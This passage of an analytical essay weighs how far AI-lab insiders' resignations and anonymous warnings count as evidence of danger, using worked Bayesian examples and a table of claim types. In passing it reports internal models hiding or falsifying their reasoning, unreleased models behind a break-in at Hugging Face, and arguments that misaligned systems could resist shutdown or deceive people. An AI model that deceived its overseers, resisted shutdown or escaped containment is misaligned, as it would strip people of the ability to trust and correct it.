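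One reply is that the statement's best-known supporters think the danger is real. Tegmark and Nate Soares, who also signed, believe that AI could kill everyone, and they are angry with Anthropic for saying so and building it anyway. Other signatories want AI to advance faster and presumably find such fears overblown. Both groups could sign because the statement criticises Anthropic's conduct without saying how likely catastrophe is. Some signatories also have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded Elon Musk's lab xAI and now runs another AI company.

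Warnings can also cost companies money. On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the risk of losing control of AI, and their complaint quotes leading figures at all five companies acknowledging the threat. This legal risk is some reason to doubt that the warnings are marketing, although the companies may have judged that the benefits outweighed it, or not thought of it.

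The share price is weaker evidence. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* cites a Yahoo Finance report that Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time on 24 November, the day Mills published her article on worried staff. But the shares fell in premarket trading, which starts at 4 a.m. Eastern time on the Nasdaq, and the article appeared at 5:45, so the fall may have begun before it was published.

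The best reply to the charge that these warnings are marketing is that many people who warn of extinction have no AI products to sell. Bostrom wrote about the risk in 2002, years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Most of the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys do not run labs, and many of them see at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Coxon wrote in his resignation thread that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", and he is easier to believe because he left before his shares vested.

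The charge that warnings of extinction are marketing is a good reason to give little weight to an executive's warning as evidence. If he would talk about extinction whether or not he believed in it, his warning is almost no evidence that he does. The charge is a much weaker objection to warnings from people who have left the labs. It doesn't apply to the argument that a misaligned system could resist shutdown, because the strength of that argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

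### How many warnings to expect anyway

An insider's views may also be unusual among the people who saw the same things. A large lab employs thousands of people, and a few of them are likely to be very worried regardless of the actual danger.

Imagine a lab with 3,000 employees. If the danger is low, each person has a 0.1% chance per year of resigning with a public warning. If it is high, the chance is 0.3%. The lab can then expect three warnings a year in the first case and nine in the second. For a chance *p* per person, the probability of at least one warning is:

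P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^3,000

If the chance that at least one person resigns with a warning is 95% when the danger is low and more than 99.9% when it is high, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.05. Someone who put the probability of high danger at 10%, and then learned only that somebody had resigned with a warning, should raise it to about 10.5%.

The total number of warnings is much more informative. For exactly nine, the ratio is:

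(0.003 / 0.001)^9 × (0.997 / 0.999)^2,991 ≈ 19,683 × 0.0025 ≈ 49

Nine warnings therefore favour high danger by about 49 to 1, and would raise a 10% belief to about 84%. In the formula, each of the nine people who spoke triples the odds, while each of the 2,991 who did not lowers them by only about 0.2%, which adds up to a reduction by a factor of about 400. A news report that features only the nine would make the evidence look about 400 times stronger than it is.

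| What an outsider learns about the year | Which level of danger it favours |
|---|---|
| At least one warning | High, by 1.05 to 1 |
| Exactly three | Low, by 15 to 1 |
| Exactly five | Low, by 1.7 to 1 |
| Exactly six | High, by 1.8 to 1 |
| Exactly nine | High, by 49 to 1 |

In this example, five resignations in a year are slightly reassuring, because high danger should have led more people to resign. They would still feel like a crisis and get a lot of newspaper coverage.

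The calculation treats the resignations as independent, but real ones probably aren't. Colleagues talk, and someone who sees a resignation win praise and attention may find it easier to follow. Suppose that three people decide to leave on their own and each inspires two others who would otherwise have kept quiet. Suppose also that they would inspire these others whether the danger was low or high. The public still counts nine warnings, but only three are independent, so the evidence then favours low danger by 15 to 1.

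That example is extreme, because followers usually have reasons of their own. An engineer may be worried but not dare to speak until a colleague does, and people may be more likely to follow when the danger is high. With some imitation, the correct odds lie somewhere between 49 to 1 for high danger and 15 to 1 for low danger. To narrow that range much, an outsider would need to know why each person left.

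The two rates are also invented, and real ones could vary for reasons unrelated to danger. Staff at a fairly safe lab may issue nine warnings a year because the lab recruits people who care about safety, while staff at a less safe lab may issue none because its exit agreements frighten them. Comparing one lab's warnings over several years in which its rules and hiring stayed roughly the same would make more sense than comparing two labs. Even then, the warnings would reflect only the danger that staff perceive. If they all share a mistaken theory, nine independent resignations will show only that many of them believe it.

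Mills's article has a similar problem. She had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a newspaper story, but 25 people would be less than 1% of a single lab with 3,000 staff, and her sources came from two companies and elsewhere. They told her that many of their colleagues agreed with them, and they may be right. But people tend to know colleagues who think as they do, so even an honest source on a safety team could overestimate how worried the whole company is.

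### Whether anyone else confirms it

Agreement among several people is stronger evidence if they learned what they know separately. Mills's report is somewhat stronger because it covers staff at two competing companies, and an engineer at OpenAI would not normally see Anthropic's test results. But researchers change employers, as Coxon did, have friends at rival labs, and read the same essays. Agreement between staff at the two companies is probably stronger evidence than agreement within one team, but weaker than agreement between strangers.

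News coverage can make one set of witnesses look like several. IBTimes UK took its account of the models from Axios, so both accounts came from the same two dozen people. IBTimes UK also quoted the commentator Andrew Curran, who said that people he knew at the labs had begun to change their attitudes in June. His statement is separate confirmation only if those people were not among Mills's sources, and readers can't check this because neither Mills nor Curran names them.

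Public evidence supports part of what they told her. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Readers can therefore accept that these models are unusually capable without trusting an anonymous employee. Unreleased models were also responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, which shows that at least one company had trouble containing them.

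In the statements that Mills printed, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied that its staff were worried. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. These admissions came only days after Anthropic sold shares to the public, when it had good reason to sound reassuring. They support the claim that control is difficult but do not confirm that it has become impossible.

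Representative Greg Casar responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". A hearing would help if members of Congress obtained the test records and asked each witness what they had personally seen. If members asked only how frightened the witnesses were, they would only get more p(doom) estimates.

### Observation or forecast

One researcher told Mills that if companies make models smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". This is a prediction about models that did not yet exist, although it sounds like inside information. Mills's article contains several kinds of claim, and readers would need different evidence to check each.

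| Claim in the November report | Kind of claim | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Some internal models hide their reasoning | Observation | Independent evaluators repeat the tests |
| Many employees think the models are unsafe to release | Report of other people's opinions | An anonymous survey of all staff |
| Executives will choose profits over safety | Forecast about people | Compare later releases with the companies' safety rules |
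| Smarter models will successfully deceive people | Forecast about technology | Examine the argument and test it on successive models |

On the last claim, an engineer who has several times seen a model write a false account of its reasoning deserves more attention than someone who has only read about it. But the forecast also depends on whether and how quickly researchers develop better ways to monitor models. Safety researchers at universities or non-profits may know as much about that as lab staff do.

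Forecasts with dates at least let the public check later who was right. Kokotajlo has published many, some about events in the next year or two. If those come true, people will have a reason unrelated to his former job to take his next forecast of AI progress more seriously. They will learn less about whether his 70% estimate is right, because it depends on more than the speed of progress.
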